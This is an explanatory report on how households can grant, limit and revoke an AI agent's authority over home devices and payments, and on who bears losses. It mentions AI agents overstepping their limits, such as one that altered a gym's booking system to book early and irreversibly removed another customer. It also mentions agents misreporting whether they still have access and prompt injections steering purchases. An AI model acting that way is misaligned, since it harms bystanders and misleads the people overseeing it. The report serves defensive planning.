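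The interruption could be serious. If a family's heating permission expires in January while an elderly relative is alone in the house, the relative may not know why the rooms are getting cold. A household can reduce this risk in several ways:

- Set the end date for a season when failure does little harm, such as late spring for the heating.
- Have the home system warn two people at least a week ahead, so that the warning doesn't depend on one person's inbox.
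- Give the device a safe fallback. The thermostat should return to its own schedule when the agent loses access, not stay at the last temperature the agent chose.
- Keep essential protection, such as preventing frozen pipes, in the device's own settings, where it needs no token.

With a fallback in place, expiry is a good default. An hour may be enough for a short job, while a year seems reasonable for a continuing one such as heating. When Balash and colleagues asked how often people would want to reapprove connected apps, 59% chose once a year and 29% once a month. About half also agreed that apps should seek approval every time they used the account, but approval fatigue would probably set in quickly for most of them.

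Different permissions can end on different dates. Watson describes an app that holds a short-lived token for financial data and a long-lived one for basic details. An agent could keep its heating permission for a year but have access to the energy supplier's website for only a day at a time. Short-lived permissions take more work to approve, so they make sense mainly where the agent could do the most harm.

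Households need to be able to revoke a permission even if it has an expiry date. An expiry date in May doesn't help if the agent starts misbehaving in January, and the automations the agent wrote will keep running after its access ends.

### A revocation drill

A household can test whether it can take authority back by practising before anything goes wrong. It should first check that the agent answers a harmless request, such as one for the hall temperature, so that a failed request after access is withdrawn is evidence that the withdrawal worked. Someone who can run the heating by hand should be at home. The person doing the drill should use a phone or computer that the agent cannot control.

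1. Stop the current task in the agent's app and cancel any tasks it has scheduled. Check for anything it has left half done, such as an open window.
2. Remove the agent's admin rights, because it could use them to restore its other access. In Home Assistant, this means deleting the agent's token or login from the account that created it. With Google Home MCP, it means removing the connection from the Google account. If the agent helped to set up the Google Cloud project, remove its access to that too.
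3. Disconnect the agent from email, where password resets arrive. Then disconnect it from accounts that can spend money, and finally from any remaining devices.
4. Look in the device makers' own accounts, such as those for the lights and the lock, for connections that bypass the main home system.
5. Delete any users, tokens, email forwarding rules and unwanted automations that the agent created. A list or backup from before the agent arrived makes these much easier to find.
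6. Change any password, door code or alarm code the agent has seen, and sign out of other sessions on those accounts. Doing this before disconnecting email could let the agent read the new details.
7. Delete the agent's old sessions, and any tokens left in settings files.

To check the result, the family can repeat its harmless request in a new session. Michael and Roesner tested revocation similarly, by asking the agent to repeat an earlier action and checking whether the menus showed the change. The request is also worth trying in an old session before the family deletes that session in the last step. If a request still works, the family should wait an hour and try again, since an access token may not have expired yet. If it works after that, the agent probably has an overlapping permission or a second token.

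To confirm that an agent has lost access, a household should check the home system's log rather than rely on the agent's answer alone. The log should show either a rejected call or no call at all, whereas the agent may report that it has no access when it has not tried, or repeat a temperature it read earlier. For a lock that relies on phones, the family should also try the door with the revoked phone in airplane mode.

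In an emergency, the family may not have time for every step. If the agent ignores the stop button and runs on a computer in the house, someone can switch that computer off. If it runs in the cloud, disconnecting the home from the internet will usually keep it away from the devices, but it will still have access to the family's email. The family should therefore revoke the agent's access from a phone with its own data connection. Offline devices may miss the revocation, so the family should test them again once they are back online.

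After the drill, the family can reconnect the agent with only the permissions it needs to run the heating and wait a week before restoring any others. If nobody misses a permission in that time, the family has little reason to grant it again.

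## How much spending power should an agent hold, and who bears a loss?

A family that cuts off an agent's access to its card stops new purchases but doesn't get back the money already spent. The family's loss depends on how much the agent could spend before anyone noticed, and on whether a bank, a shop or the agent's maker has to refund the money. The family can set a spending limit itself, but refunds are harder to predict because most of the relevant laws predate software that can make purchases.

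### Four ways for an agent to pay

- **A saved card.** The agent uses a card that a shop has on file, or types in the number. It can spend up to the credit limit, or whatever is in the account behind a debit card.
- **A bank login.** The agent can transfer money directly, and the same login may open a savings account and years of statements. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) warns that a shopping task could give software more access to a bank account than the purchase requires.
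- **A virtual card.** The bank or card company issues a separate card number for online use. Some let the customer set a spending limit, restrict the number to one shop, or cancel it without replacing the main card.
- **A payment token.** A payment company issues a credential for a particular purchase. It fails if the merchant is different, the amount is too high or the time has run out.

A saved card or bank login gives an agent standing authority over almost everything in the account. A virtual card with a limit gives it standing authority over a fixed sum, and a token for one purchase gives it per-task authority. The virtual card is the most practical choice for now because it works at almost any online shop, while a token works only at shops that support it.

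### How Google's Agent Payments Protocol works

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, PayPal and Etsy, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and a Payment Mandate covers the money. Either can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, covering one particular basket.

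Suppose a parent asks an agent to buy a pair of school shoes if the price falls below $60. Under the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would work like this:

1. **The limits.** The agent drafts open mandates for the shoes, with the size, the highest price and an expiry date.
2. **The approval.** A screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows the parent these limits. Once the parent approves, the signed mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
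3. **The basket.** When the price falls, the shop sends the agent a signed copy of the basket.
4. **The agent's signature.** The agent signs closed mandates for that basket. They contain a hash, a kind of fingerprint calculated from the basket, so they will not match any other.
5. **The checks.** The company that holds the parent's payment details compares the payment with the limits and releases a credential for it. The shop checks the goods in the same way, and its payment processor checks that the credential fits the basket.
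6. **The receipts.** The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

If the parent is present, they approve the final basket themselves and the agent needs no open mandates.

If a prompt injection persuades the agent to buy a $400 phone, the purchase should fail at the fifth step because ordinary code makes the checks. But as *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out, AP2 does not control how the agent decides. An attacker could still steer it toward a bad $59 pair of shoes. The agent also drafts the limits, so the parent has to notice if the screen shows $600 instead of $60.

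AP2 has other weak points. It forbids an agent to present a second mandate unless the first was unsuccessful, which should prevent it from buying the shoes twice. But AP2 relies on the agent to follow this rule, even though it elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. According to *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), the specification also fails to enforce limits on who receives the money. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that the agent's provider, instead of the user, may hold the key that signs a mandate. The record is then weaker evidence of what the user approved, because it depends on a company that may be a party to the dispute.

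*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined AP2 and three other schemes with a program that searches for message sequences that break a security rule. Of the 86 test cases, 46 reproduced known or calibration cases and 40 revealed previously undocumented problems. These are gaps in specifications and code, not thefts. They often arise because each step is valid by itself but the whole transaction no longer matches what the user authorised.

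### Other schemes, and which are in use

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) leaves the merchant in charge of the checkout. The agent pays with a token limited by amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry, according to Jiang and colleagues. ACP therefore mainly restricts the payment, while AP2 also produces a signed record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

Visa and Mastercard are adapting their existing card systems. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce spending controls that match it and keep records. Visa added duties for agent platforms on 24 October 2026 but no separate dispute rules for agents' purchases, according to Chargeflow, which sells payment-dispute software. Adams reports in *Payment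 giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (2026) that the two networks are also working with Ant International on a common way to identify agents.

Of the schemes that Jiang and colleagues examined, x402 has the clearest evidence of heavy use. It reported more than 75 million transactions in 30 days, but it builds payment into requests for web pages and online services, so this number is weak evidence of how much households use agents to shop.

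Household agents that buy without a person's final approval seem to be rare. Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* describes agents that search for products but leave the cardholder to approve the payment. Sataua's *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were still developing ways for agents to buy, and that many consumers were wary of letting agents make the final decision. AP2 and ACP have published specifications and large backers, but this is evidence of preparation, not wide use. A household can use either one only if its agent, its payment company and the shop all support it.

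### Fraud, mistakes and regret

A household can lose money in three ways that the law treats differently. A fraudster may steal a card number and buy a television. The agent may make a mistake, such as ordering the wrong size. Or it may follow every instruction and still buy something the user regrets.

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a mistake that would be hard to prove. A user asks an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. The purchase goes through because a token the user approved weeks earlier still allows checkout, and the shop never sees the new instruction.

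The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require evidence linking the records of all the companies involved.

Some cases fall between these kinds of loss. Goodwin gives the example of a flight that meets all the user's criteria but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user may call this a mistake, while the agent's provider may call it regret. A purchase caused by a prompt injection has a fraudster behind it, but the agent paid using access the household had given it.

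### US bank accounts and debit cards

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers lose through unauthorised transfers. Govinfo's *§ 1693. Congressional findings and declaration of purpose* defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave a card, code or other means of access, until the consumer notifies the bank that this person's transfers "are no longer authorized".

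The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes official comments on Regulation E, which implements the Act. Under its *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives someone, such as a family member or co-worker, access and authority to make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority. Access obtained through fraud or robbery does not count as access the consumer gave.

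Lawyers disagree about how this applies to an AI agent. Goodwin considers the question largely settled, because a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is normally responsible for what follows. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats it as open, asking whether letting an agent into an account counts as providing an access device, and what happens if someone compromises the agent. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warns that banks may end up covering losses from agents' mistakes.

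The word "person" is part of the difficulty. If an agent counts as a person to whom the consumer gave access, the exclusion applies. If it is only a tool, like a web browser, a bank could argue that the consumer made the transfer. The consumer would pay for the agent's mistake under either reading.

The consumer has a better argument if the agent holds its own token. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that an access device is something the consumer can use to start a transfer. A token that only the agent's app can use may therefore not qualify. But a consumer who keeps the goods may still have received a benefit.

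A household whose agent was hijacked has a stronger case, since it never gave the attacker access. But the bank could reply that the agent used the card, so the attacker never obtained it. Until courts or regulators settle this, a household should assume it may have to bear the loss.

Disconnecting the agent in its app does not notify the bank, so the household should also contact the bank if the agent had card details or the bank login. Under *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* (eCFR), notice by telephone, in person or in writing is enough.

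The same regulation limits the consumer's loss if a transfer does count as unauthorised. The limit is $50 for someone who reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the loss, and usually $500 for someone who reports it later. A consumer who does not report a fraudulent transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it can lose everything the thief takes after the 60 days, if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented the loss.

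### US credit cards

Credit cards offer better protection against fraud. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* generally limits the cardholder's liability to $50, and the cardholder owes nothing if someone without authority orders goods online using only the details on the card.

Credit cards have almost the same rule as debit cards for when someone exceeds the authority they were given. A cardholder who gives someone a card is liable for that person's purchases until the cardholder notifies the card company. So using a credit card does not by itself protect a household from its agent's mistakes.

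The main difference between credit and debit cards is that a credit cardholder can dispute a purchase as a billing error. This covers goods the consumer did not accept or the shop did not deliver as agreed, according to the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*. The cardholder must send written notice within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, and need not pay the disputed amount during the investigation. With a debit card, the money has already left the account.

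This right helps if the shop sends the wrong shoes, but it is less useful if the agent ordered the wrong ones, because the shop delivered what the agent agreed to buy. It does not cover complaints about the quality of goods the consumer has accepted. Goodwin warns shops that customers who regret a purchase may still claim there was a delivery problem, and that the shop usually bears the loss when the claim succeeds.

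American Express intends to go further than the law requires. In April 2026 it announced plans to cover charges caused by an agent's error, according to PYMNTS's *American Express to Back Purchases Made by Customers’ AI Agents*. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limits this coverage to US credit cards and to registered agents that have sent the company the customer's authenticated purchase intent, so an agent that simply types in a saved card number would not qualify.

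A household could also seek compensation from the agent's provider. At the November conference that PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That is the attorney's opinion, and Goodwin considers the question unresolved. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many people would pursue small claims, because legal costs are high and providers' terms often require arbitration.

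### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Banks in the EU and the UK generally have to use strong customer authentication for online payments. The customer proves their identity in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint, and the approval applies to a specific amount and payee. An agent can't provide a fingerprint, so many purchases will stop until a person approves them. Some payments are exempt, and a shop may be able to take later payments under an agreement that the customer authenticated once.

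The EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 require banks to refund unauthorised payments, usually by the end of the next business day. If a card or other means of payment is lost or stolen, the customer may have to bear up to €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK. A customer who was grossly negligent may have to bear the whole loss, and a bank could argue that giving an agent the login was grossly negligent. As in the United States, it is unclear whether a customer has consented to an agent's mistaken purchase.

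Consumers can undo a regretted online purchase more easily in the EU and the UK than in the United States, where federal law gives no general right to return online purchases. EU and UK consumers can cancel most of them within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Exceptions include fresh food, custom-made goods and hotel bookings for fixed dates.

Recent rule changes mostly concern fraud. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer. Tricking someone's agent into making the transfer may not count. In November 2025, EU legislators provisionally agreed on rules that would extend refunds to customers deceived by someone impersonating their bank.

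The EU proposal that deals most directly with agents is the Digital Fairness Act of 11 November 2026, which is not yet law. According to Chargeflow, it would require controls for consumers and disclosure of conflicts of interest when an AI agent makes a contract for someone.

| Loss | US bank account or debit card | US credit card | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster's payment | Loss usually limited to $50 or $500 if the household reports it in time | Loss limited to $50, and often nothing online | Refund, normally minus at most €50 or £35 |
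| An agent's mistake | Probably no refund from the bank | Dispute possible if the shop did not deliver as agreed | Bank refund uncertain; 14 days to cancel most purchases |
| A purchase the user regrets | The shop's returns policy | The shop's returns policy | 14 days to cancel most purchases |

### A budget for household supplies

Suppose a family spends about $220 a month on cleaning products, toiletries and pet food, and wants an agent to restock them. The family gives the agent a virtual card that works only at three approved shops, with limits of $50 per purchase and $300 per month. Someone checks the purchases every Sunday.

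The most the agent can spend between checks is the smaller of two amounts:

min(*n* × *c*, *m* × *B*)

Here *n* is the number of purchases the agent can make, *c* is the limit per purchase, *B* is the monthly budget and *m* is the number of budget months the period overlaps. An agent can make dozens of purchases in a week, so the budget is usually what limits its spending. Six purchases of $50 use up the $300 budget.

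If the week includes the end of a month, *m* is 2, and the agent could spend $300 on the 31st and another $300 on the 1st. A budget covering any 30 consecutive days would keep the maximum at $300. If the card company also allowed only two purchases between checks, the maximum would fall to $100.

The table compares this card with the alternatives for a family that has $8,000 of unused credit, $4,000 in a current account and $12,000 in savings under the same login.

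| How the agent pays | Largest loss in a week |
|---|---|
| Token for one purchase of up to $50 | $50 |
| Virtual card with the budget and the $50 limit | $300, or $600 across the end of a month |
| Virtual card with only the $50 limit | $8,000 |
| Saved credit card | $8,000 |
| Bank login | $16,000 |

These figures are for payments before any refund. A bank's transfer limits or fraud checks might stop the agent sooner, while an overdraft could increase the loss from a bank login. An alert for every purchase would let the family react within minutes if somebody reads it.

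The list of approved shops affects where the money goes, though it doesn't reduce the maximum. A family has a better chance of returning ten bottles of shampoo to a supermarket than of recovering a transfer to a stranger. The list is much weaker if it includes a marketplace with thousands of sellers, or a shop that sells gift cards, which a thief can spend elsewhere. Fixing the delivery address stops an attacker from sending the goods to another house.

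The family should have the card company or payment processor enforce these limits rather than rely on written instructions to the agent. If the family's bank does not offer virtual cards with limits, a $300 prepaid card without automatic top-up has much the same effect. In the United States, prepaid cards generally fall under the debit card rules, so the family would give up a credit card's dispute rights.

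### Many small purchases

A limit per purchase is easy to evade. An agent could spend $240 in five payments of $48, and a thief could take $9 at a time. Small payments also attract less suspicion, and many people in Yan's experiment approved a $12 insurance policy that nobody had asked for. Without a monthly budget, an agent that spent $50 an hour would use up the family's $8,000 of credit in less than seven days, so the table shows the same loss for that virtual card as for the saved card.

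This objection is a good reason not to rely on a per-purchase limit alone, but the monthly budget still caps total spending. Thirty-three payments of $9 come to $297, and the card company would decline the next one. EU payment rules similarly let banks skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, but only until a running limit of €100 or five payments since the last full check. The per-purchase limit is still useful against a single large mistake, such as ordering a $250 vacuum cleaner instead of a $25 filter.

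Subscriptions are harder to contain because a card limit restricts payments but doesn't stop an agent from taking on debts. An agent could sign up for a year of pet food at $40 a month, which is within both limits. The family could cancel the card after the first payment, but the seller might still claim the remaining $440. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that, under a law most US states have adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the contract. The family could block recurring payments where the card company allows this, but it should also look for new subscriptions in the Sunday check.

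A reasonable budget is slightly more than the job normally costs, provided the family could afford to lose all of it. Here, $300 leaves $80 for price rises and an extra bag of pet food. If the agent finds that the family needs a $120 item, a person can buy it or give the agent a token for that purchase, without changing the monthly budget.

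## Whose permission counts when several people share a home?

A family can agree on a shopping budget for its agent more easily than on who may ask it where everyone has been. Cameras, locks, heating and location records affect partners, children, guests and workers differently, and some of these people have no say in what the agent may do. Usually the person who sets up the agent decides for everyone.

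### How one person comes to decide

Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call the people who configure a smart home "pilot users" and those who live with the result "passenger users". Pilots often end up with more control, whether or not they planned to. One person buys the device, creates the account and learns the app, and anyone else who wants equal control has to do the same work.

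Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, found that residents with more technical skill could use more of a device's functions, knew more about what was happening at home and could restrict other people. The study predates home agents, but newer research describes a similar division. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Just Automate It*, visited 21 Taiwanese families and interviewed 46 parents and children. Fathers more often configured the technology, while mothers more often adjusted it when circumstances changed. For example, an air conditioner that switches off at 2 a.m. saves energy, but somebody has to notice that a child is still awake. In *Control in Context* (2026), one participant said his wife could not change a routine he had added in a device maker's app.

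An agent strengthens the pilot's position because it works through one person's login, often an administrator's. The other residents may not know the agent is there.

### What owners would let other people do

He, Golla and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, asked 425 people in the United States who should be able to use smart home functions. Each participant considered one of 22 functions, such as watching live video, and said whether each of six kinds of people should be able to use it always, sometimes or never. This survey also predates AI agents, but the functions are much like the tools agents now get.

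On average, 93.5% of participants would always let a spouse use a given device function, compared with 18.1% for a visiting relative, 10.3% for a babysitter, 8.3% for an eight-year-old and 0.7% for a neighbour. Answers also varied between functions of the same device. Most participants were happy for others to play music through a voice assistant, but 94.7% would never let an eight-year-old order goods through it, while 73.7% would sometimes let a 16-year-old do so. Only 68.4% would always let a spouse delete a smart lock's log. About 19 people answered for each function, so the figures for single functions are rough.

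Many participants said that spouses should be equals, and 89.7% would always give a spouse administrative powers. The studies of pilots and passengers show that real homes often work differently. The survey asked participants only what they would allow, so it did not measure what a babysitter or a teenager would accept.

### A month with shared controls

Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, built an app for sharing control of a smart home and tested it for a month with 19 people in seven households near Seattle. The app had separate roles for administrators, children and guests. It could limit people to devices in the room they were in, or let a child use a device only when an adult was nearby. Someone without permission could ask a more privileged resident to approve a request on the spot.

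Most households tried the restrictions for a few days and then settled on the loosest settings. Only one group of roommates kept any restrictions, on their bedroom lights, and none of them ever tried to switch on another's light. People mostly said they trusted each other. Some wanted to turn off a forgotten light from anywhere, and others found the settings too complicated.

One woman gave her husband the app's "child" role because he had accidentally paired some devices several times. Another woman let her mother-in-law control the house through an Amazon Echo, which was easier than installing the app but bypassed all its restrictions.

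These volunteers got on well and mostly had lights and sensors. Their experience suggests that a cooperative family can manage its lights without formal rules. It is weak evidence about homes where an agent can search camera footage, and it does not apply to homes where one person fears another.

### When the children came home

A parent who wants to know when the children came home could look through the door log or the camera clips, but few parents would do so every day. An agent with access to the event history, which Google Home MCP provides, can answer in seconds, and can just as easily report how often the eldest was late this month and who was with her. Parents can then use the records to supervise their children, though the same records were fairly private when nobody had time to read them.

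The answer may also be wrong. A door sensor records only that the door opened, so the agent might report the cleaner's arrival as the daughter's. It should report what the sensor recorded and leave the parent to ask the daughter. For an eight-year-old, a single message on arrival would be enough, without a searchable history. A 16-year-old should at least know which questions the agent will answer.

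The requests people make to an agent can reveal private information. *Strangers in the Room* (2020) mentions smart speakers that kept one log of everybody's requests. A similar log kept by an agent could show a parent what a teenager had asked about their health.

Domestic workers have less power to object. For *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK about cameras and speakers with AI features. Some feared that employers would use a camera's crying detection to judge how quickly workers responded to a baby. One, who had found a previous worker's data still stored in an employer's home, said the camera seemed to be "watching what kind of person I am". Participants also saw benefits, such as footage that could settle a disagreement with a child. The study did not include device inspections or interviews with employers,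 so its findings describe how the monitoring felt to workers. With an agent, an employer could get a similar assessment from an ordinary camera by asking how long the baby had cried each day.

### Whom does the agent answer?

An agent connected through an administrator's account can see what the administrator can see. If anyone in the kitchen can talk to it, a guest may learn things that the home app would not show them, much as the mother-in-law used the Echo to get around the app's restrictions. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), which concerns virtual environments, identifies two problems for shared agents: working out when someone is addressing them, and deciding what information about the other people present to use.

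*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 models serve several people at once. The chat systems had only one role for users, so the researchers labelled each message with its sender's name. In one test, the model had to protect confidential office records from people who falsely claimed to be authorised, while still helping authorised users.

Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 out of 100 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping authorised users, while GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 and 92.9. Newer models may do better, and results from an office with simulated staff may not apply to families. But a curious teenager can make far more than ten attempts. Yang and colleagues favour authorisation checks outside the model. In a home, the system would identify the person asking and give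 the agent only the records that person may see.

Conflicting requests also caused mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when users agreed and 86.8% when they did not, even though the test specified whose authority ranked higher. Two partners who want the bedroom at 18 and 22 degrees have no such ranking, so the agent needs a rule, and the residents should choose it. In *MAP* (2025), a care robot's instructions were to serve residents in alphabetical order if their needs conflicted. That rule is predictable, but it always puts the same residents last. The instructions for a thermostat were better because they included a normal temperature that the roommates had agreed on.

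### Google Home's Member role

Google Home divides people into admins and members. According to 9to5Google's *Google details Home app ‘Member’ role with limited access, support for children*, Google made the Member role widely available with version 3.33 of its app. Google may have changed the details since.

| Power | Admin | Member |
|---|---|---|
| Basic controls, including live camera views | Yes | Yes |
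| Device settings and household automations | Yes | Only if given Settings access |
| Camera, lock and presence history | Yes | Only if given Activity access |
| Adding or removing people and devices | Yes | No |
| Sharing devices and data with other companies' services | Yes | No |
| Deleting history | Yes | No |

Children under 13 can join only as members, and only if they belong to the family's Google group.

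The role stops a guest from adding devices or reading the history, but its permissions are still coarse. Members can watch live video by default, yet 57.1% of the people He, Golla and colleagues asked about live video would never let a visiting relative watch it. Activity access covers cameras, locks and presence together, so a parent cannot use it to show a babysitter only the lock's history. According to *Contextualizing Interpersonal Data Sharing in Smart Homes*, such all-or-nothing sharing can easily reveal too much.

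The member role also restricts members without protecting them from admins' decisions. An admin can share the home's data with another company's service, and the list of permissions doesn't require members to agree. Members also can't delete footage of themselves.

### When the administrator is the danger

Abusers already use smart homes for coercive control, a pattern of monitoring, isolation and threats by which one person dominates another, often a partner. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) describes abusers who control the temperature, hot water and lighting to exert power. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) describes people who track, manipulate and threaten partners using access they legitimately have. Zeng and Roesner say some abusers also pass off remote harassment as automatic behaviour by the devices.

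An agent would make it easier for an abusive administrator to monitor and control a partner. The administrator could ask for a nightly summary of when the partner went out and who visited, or an alert whenever the front door opens after nine. They could also have the agent turn the heating down whenever the partner is alone, then blame a fault. None of this requires a prompt injection or a stolen token, and confirmation prompts do not help because they go to the abuser. A model might refuse an openly abusive request, but "tell me when my wife gets home" could also come from a considerate husband who wants to know when to start dinner.

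Organisations that support survivors of domestic abuse, such as Refuge in the UK and the National Network to End Domestic Violence in the United States, advise making a safety plan, if possible with a trained advocate, before removing devices or changing passwords. They also recommend seeking help on a phone or computer that the abuser cannot monitor.

Cutting off an agent suddenly can be dangerous when its administrator is abusive. The abuser may notice within minutes, realise that their partner is preparing to leave, and turn to violence after losing control by other means. Disconnecting accounts or resetting devices can also destroy evidence. The revocation drill described earlier is therefore only for homes where nobody is afraid. A survivor may be safer leaving the agent connected until they are somewhere else, and making sensitive calls and searches away from the house.

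### Four rules for joint authority

A household could leave everything to one administrator, give people separate roles, require consent from those affected, or require two people to approve sensitive changes, as some companies do before wiping devices. The table shows how each rule would work in four situations.

| Rule | Emergency | Teenager | Departing partner | Dependent adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
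| One administrator | Fast, unless the administrator is the casualty | One parent decides alone | Whoever has the account keeps control | Nobody checks the carer |
| Separate roles | Works if someone else already has the necessary power | Can use devices without seeing everyone's history | Two admins may race to remove each other | The carer gets only the access that care requires |
| Consent from those affected | Too slow unless people agreed beforehand | Has a say | Can refuse further monitoring | May be unable to consent |
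| Two-person approval | Dangerous if the second person does not answer | Parents check each other, but the teenager has no vote | Can block their own removal | A second relative can check the carer |

Separate roles are the best starting point because they do the least harm when they fail. The household can require two adults to approve any change that lets the agent learn more about other people, such as access to camera history. Withdrawing that access should take only one person, so that nobody needs another's agreement to stop being watched. This one-person rule should not extend to removing a resident's own access, because one partner could use it to shut the other out of the heating controls. Wall controls and ordinary keys protect against that better than any setting.

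Households should choose an emergency helper in advance. *Smart Home beyond the Home*, which surveyed 163 device owners, argues that smart homes need to provide for trusted people who live elsewhere. A neighbour with a key can let paramedics in even if the administrator is unconscious and the internet is down.

Parents are responsible for a teenager's safety, so the teenager's consent cannot always settle the matter. But parents can ask the teenager before connecting an agent, keep it out of bedrooms, and reduce what it reports as the child gets older.

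When a partner moves out, their right to see inside the home should end without requiring their approval. If the departing partner is the only administrator, the one who stays may have to reset the devices and set them up again under a new account. Having two administrators avoids this problem in an amicable separation, but in an abusive one the safety plan takes priority.

Relatives of an adult with dementia often have to weigh safety against privacy. In *Strangers in the Room*, some participants thought the advantages of monitoring devices outweighed their concerns about a relative's autonomy. Relatives can still choose the least intrusive monitoring, such as a message that the person is up and about instead of video of the bedroom. A second relative, who does not provide the daily care, could approve any increase in monitoring. If the person with dementia objects to a camera, relatives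 should take the objection seriously even if the person cannot follow the details.

Consent means less when it comes from an employee. Some of the workers whom He, Lei and colleagues interviewed felt unable to refuse a job with intrusive cameras because they feared losing their income or visa. An employer should therefore not treat a nanny's agreement as permission for everything the agent can do. One worker suggested a contract requiring employers to erase recordings when the job ends. If the household uses an agent, the employer should also have to erase any summaries and notes the agent has made about the worker.

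## Which actions should be standing, which confirmed and which withheld?

Once the people in a home agree on who decides, they have to settle what the agent may do. For each action, they can give the agent standing authority, require confirmation every time, or withhold authority and do it themselves.

Researchers, companies and security agencies disagree about how many actions an agent should have standing authority to take. Some would allow almost none. Others would allow most and rely on monitoring and undo to deal with mistakes. Still others would sort actions by how much harm they could do.

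### The case against standing authority

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the more control people hand to an agent, the greater the risk to them. It opposes agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. A home agent that can add tools to its system is closer to that kind of agent than one that only dims the lights.

A more practical version of this position is that access should nearly always be temporary. Parkinson and colleagues would grant an agent everything beyond a small baseline only temporarily, and suggest that some permissions should never become permanent, even if they are acceptable briefly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations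 to use credentials that expire when the job is complete.

One reason is that an approval can outlast the circumstances that justified it. The agencies describe a customer-support agent that gets broad access at start-up. After an attacker takes over one of its components, the agent still relies on the old approval to reach customers' accounts.

Nobody can misuse an expired permission, but a job like heating is ongoing, so the family would have to keep renewing the permission or approve every change. The agencies suggest considering less risky ways to do repetitive tasks. In a home, that could mean a timer or a fixed automation, which would suit many families.

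### The case for monitoring and undo

Judging an action by its result is often easier than predicting the result from a prompt. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes letting an agent act first, then giving the user a way to undo what it did. For example, the system could save a copy of an email before deleting it.

Patil and colleagues accept that undoing an agent's actions isn't always possible. An email, for example, can be recalled only for a short time after it is sent. They would therefore limit the damage in advance, for instance by letting the agent read emails but not send them. They also note that a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not want the agent to deal with their bank.

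Experienced users seem to move in this direction. According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they were watching it instead of approving each step. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions when a second model reviews its actions.

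The study also found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. That is a good argument for relying on undo, but at the same rate, a home agent taking 20 actions a day would take about 58 irreversible actions a year.

A better AI model does not make an action easier to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, actions that can be reversed exactly, actions that can only be made up for at a cost, and actions that can't be made up for at all. In a home, these might be reading a thermostat, switching on a lamp, buying shoes that cost $8 to return, and erasing the only copy of a photograph.

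Monitoring can also miss harm to other people. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The agent also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. The user might have noticed only that the booking had worked. Passi and Singh write in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that agents act quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can spread.

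### The case for grading by consequence

The six agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve any action where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting important records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent may still ask more often than the rules require, as Anthropic trains Claude to do when a request is unclear.

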